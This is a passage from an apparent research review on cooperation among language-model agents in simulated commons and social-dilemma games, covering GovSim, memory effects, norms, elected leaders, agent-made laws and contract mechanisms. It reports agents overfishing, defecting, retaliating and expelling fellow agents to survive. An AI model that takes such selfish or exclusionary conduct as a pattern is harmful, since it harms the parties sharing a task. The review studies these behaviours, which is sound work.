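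## Communication, memory and sanctions

An agent that wrongly suspects the others of overfishing could ask them about it, check its record of their past catches, or rely on a rule that penalizes anyone who takes too much. Experiments that change only how agents reason hold communication, memory and sanctions constant, so some of the cooperation credited to reasoning may depend on them.

### Talking after the catch

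Piatti and colleagues switched off the monthly conversations for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Over-usage was 22% higher without the conversations. About 24% of these models' catches had counted as over-usage when they could talk, so the share rose to about 46% if the 22% means percentage points, or to about 29% if it is a relative increase.

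Because the first harvest comes before any talk, the test shows only that conversation helps models that can already get through the first month.

In the written tests, models choosing alone acted sustainably at most 30% of the time, but most conversations in the simulation ended with a limit at or below the sustainable level. Talking may help because if one agent works out that 10 tons is safe, the others can adopt its answer without doing the calculation. It may also help because once agents agree on a limit, each knows what to expect from the others.

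Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify what the agents said. Negotiation made up 54% of utterances, sharing information and proposing solutions 45%, and excuses or punishment 1%. The split between the two large categories is rough, because the paper's introduction gives 62% for negotiation, and a human checker agreed with only 72% of the model's more detailed labels. But the agents clearly spent little time reprimanding each other, and those that had taken a lot of fish usually avoided the subject. Discussion could still change behavior. In one run, a greedy newcomer caught a large amount at first, then cut back after discussions with the other four agents.

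A conversation also gives each agent more text to reason from before its next catch, so some of the benefit may come from extra deliberation rather than from the agreement. To separate the two, an experimenter could have the agents that cannot communicate write private notes of the same length.

### Talk with and without penalties

People also manage a shared resource better when they can talk. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used the eight-player harvesting game in which selfish players should earn about 40% of the best possible total. Each player had 25 tokens. In some versions, players could pay to fine another player.

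| What the players could do | Share of the maximum earned | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could not talk did worse than selfish players were predicted to do. Groups that could talk did much better, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Fines without talk reduced overharvesting, but their cost wiped out the gain. The groups in the last row had chosen to have fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

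GovSim is closest to the third row, with repeated talk and no formal penalties. Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, which has no talk, is closer to the fourth. In that game, o3-mini on high effort also earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. The lack of talk may therefore have contributed to its poor result, along with the way it reasoned.

### Remembering earlier rounds

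*The Memory Curse* tests whether agents cooperate more when they can see more past rounds. Seven open-weight models played four repeated games against copies of themselves, for up to 500 rounds. The agents were told to maximize their long-term reward and that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The experimenters varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

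With no history, most models rarely cooperated in the public goods game. This makes sense for selfish agents, because they can't reward or punish actions they don't remember. Seeing two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but longer histories often lowered it again. GPT-OSS-120B contributed 75% of the time with two rounds of history and 4% with 80. By the paper's count, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, although some declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in a trust game, for example, fell only from 38% to 35%.

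The likely cause is that one defection provokes another, and a long history keeps both visible to the models. To test this, the experimenters kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history must matter, not just its length.

They also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning with agents that gave only a decision. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. But the paper's most striking comparisons use whichever game showed the largest drop for each model. Results in the public goods game were more mixed. The table shows average earnings per round, with later rounds discounted slightly. Each player earns 1.00 if nobody contributes and 1.50 if everyone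 does.

| Model | 2 rounds, no reasoning | 2 rounds, reasoning | 80 rounds, no reasoning | 80 rounds, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.27 |
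| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.49 |

With 80 rounds of history, reasoning lowered earnings in four models, made little difference in two, and raised them in Gemma, which contributed nothing when it answered directly. GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its cooperation as the history grew, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. In this game, the long history alone caused much of the harm, and reasoning made it somewhat worse in some models.

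What a model reasons about may matter more. The experimenters fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. The fine-tuned model contributed almost every time when given 80 rounds of history, up from 50%, and cooperated far more in the other three games. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

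None of the four games has a resource that can run out, unlike the fish in GovSim's lake. There, the current stock already reflects past overfishing, so an agent doesn't need a long record to estimate how much it can safely catch. It needs the record mainly to identify who broke a promise. A long memory might therefore add little to an agent's forecast while giving it more reasons to retaliate.

### Whether agents use what they see

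Remembering what others did helps an agent only if it responds sensibly. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this in a game modeled on the risk of climate disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. There are ten rounds, and in every round a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group misses the target, they lose everything they have kept with probability p. When everyone pays an equal share of 20, each keeps 20. When nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when

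20 > 40(1 − p), so when p > 1/2.

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of copies of one model, all except Grok contributed about 20 units each at every risk level above zero. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone.

Huynh and colleagues then put one model with five scripted partners who never paid. One player can't reach the target of 120 units alone, and after six or seven rounds the payments so far made failure certain. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna practically stopped paying then, but Qwen paid another 12 units on average and Grok another 11. Across 1,000 games with various scripted partners, the models played optimally in only 186, and in all of these the best strategy was to pay the usual equal share.

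The study didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. Qwen and Grok, which kept paying when it gained them nothing, were both non-reasoning versions, but they differ from the other models in many other ways. Better calculation might not have changed how much the models paid. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy earned more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at different levels of risk, yet they went on paying about the same. A strong aversion to risk could explain some of this, but not why Claude and Gemini paid when there was no risk.

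### Norms and leaders

The lasting fishing groups that Ostrom studied made many of their own rules, and researchers have begun to let language models do the same. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents a shared fishery without telling them how their catches affected their payoffs. Each round, the agents chose how hard to fish and could give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. They could also see how other agents were doing and imitate the successful ones, and they voted on a norm written in ordinary language. A run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

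Gupta and colleagues tested the effects of voting and learning from other agents by removing one or both in runs with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Learning alone raised the average only to just under 18 rounds, perhaps because agents copied whoever was profiting from overfishing. Voting alone raised it to 27.

The average for voting combines very different results across models. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted about 17 rounds, while those of the other two models lasted 32. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a shared norm was enough for R1 in most conditions, whereas GPT-4o did better when it could also learn from others. R1 also adjusted its targets faster as it saw how the fishery responded. This suggests that reasoning models use norms better, although the three models also differ in other ways.

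Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. Eight agents fished for up to six rounds, and the fish stock regrew at a randomly varying rate. Before each harvest, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected one candidate as leader. The leader could advise the group but couldn't control anyone's catch. Across tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of which used groups of 20 agents, having an elected leader raised the group's total catch by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6% compared with having none.

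The election itself may explain little of the improvement. Candidates' personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive, while every agent in the leaderless groups was neutral. In one set of runs with GPT-4o, groups lasted 1.9 rounds without a leader, 4.5 with elected leaders, 5.8 with a permanent leader who cared about the group, and 1.1 with a permanent competitive leader. Elections helped mostly because voters strongly preferred candidates who put the group first. Agents with a leader also hear the leader's policy before the first harvest, when GovSim's ordinary agents haven't yet talked.

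Faulkner and colleagues describe GPT-4o as a thinking model and GPT-4.1 as a non-thinking one. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense, so their results can't show whether reasoning models make better use of leaders.

### Laws written as programs

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* gives agents more power by making the laws they pass take effect automatically. Before each vote, the system tests the proposed law on a copy of the simulation. On a lake with enough fish for everyone, lawmaking raised the share of runs that reached the end without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

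In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, but the five agents need 35. Even with lawmaking, only 1 of 40 runs reached the end without an agent starving. The experiment then changed one condition at a time.

| Change to the harshest version | Runs without starvation, of 40 | Average number of agents left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.45 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 |
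| One agent passes laws without a vote | 6 | 0.47 |
| A starting reserve of 100 units, which the agents can vote to share | 11 | 1.40 |

Comparing the same models with and without extended reasoning, as here, is more informative than comparing GPT-4o with R1. Reasoning helped the agents use their powers, and they passed almost three times as many laws. But all eleven successful groups survived by expelling members, who didn't count as having starved. Giving the groups more to share, through the reserve, worked as often as making them reason longer, and ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five agents.

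Agents often proposed expulsions that could have saved the group and then voted them down. In a separate test, the models voted on versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it.

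### Mechanisms for selfish agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rules meant to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They told six models to maximize their own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Some rules had agents play the same partner repeatedly, or meet new partners and see their past behavior. Others let agents hand their choice to a mediator, or sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what each did.

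A contract can remove the dilemma. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

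The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last two columns compare one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on and off.

| Mechanism | All six models | Gemini, reasoning on | Gemini, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| Reputation, own record only | 32% | 28% | 20% |
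| Repetition | 59% | 63% | 65% |
| Mediation | 70% | 87% | 85% |
| Contracts | 80% | 106% | 114% |

(Payments from other players can take a model above 100%.)

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, even those that didn't reason before answering. With mediation or contracts, most of them did well. The differences between Gemini's results with and without reasoning were small compared with the uncertainty.

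Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more. Without a mechanism, average payoffs fell from 7% to 2% of the cooperative level. With repetition, mediation or contracts, they rose to 99% or more. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, selfish strategies took over large groups that played repeatedly without mediation or contracts. Repetition works better between two players because a player can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else.

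### Better rules or better reasoners

Some researchers conclude that the rules around agents deserve more attention than the agents themselves. Huang, Truong and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that individually safe agents can still do harm together when they share finite resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes aligning the system as a whole through the agents' roles, incentives, monitoring and accountability. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for experiments that compare institutions systematically, with humans keeping authority over goals and acceptable risks.

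CoopEval is good evidence for this position. The same six models rose from 7% to 80% of the cooperative payoff when they could sign contracts, while switching Gemini's reasoning on or off changed little. Rules also determine how much each agent may take, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies groups in which one agent has the right to everything the others leave.

The opposing argument is that institutions work only if agents reason well enough to create and maintain them. In CoopEval, agents had to propose and vote on their own mediators and contracts. GPT-4o reached only 24% of the cooperative payoff with mediation and 45% with contracts. R1 made better use of voting than GPT-4o did, and extended reasoning helped agents pass the laws they needed on the shrinking lake. But Gemini handled contracts about as well without reasoning, so the necessary skill may come from a model's training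 rather than from longer thinking before each decision.

How much agents need to understand depends on who makes and enforces the rules. CoopEval's software carried out every contract automatically, and its games had no resource whose state could change. A developer who can monitor every catch and penalize overfishing doesn't need agents that understand why the limit is 10 tons. Agents that have to govern themselves need to understand more, especially when there isn't enough for everyone. On the harshest lake, fishing alone couldn't feed all five agents, so better reasoning without laws wouldn't have been enough. Laws without extended reasoning almost never prevented starvation either.

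Even a well-enforced rule can fail if circumstances change. A fixed limit of 10 tons per agent is safe only while GovSim's lake is full. A better rule would limit each agent to a tenth of the current stock, but an agent has to work that out before the group can adopt it.
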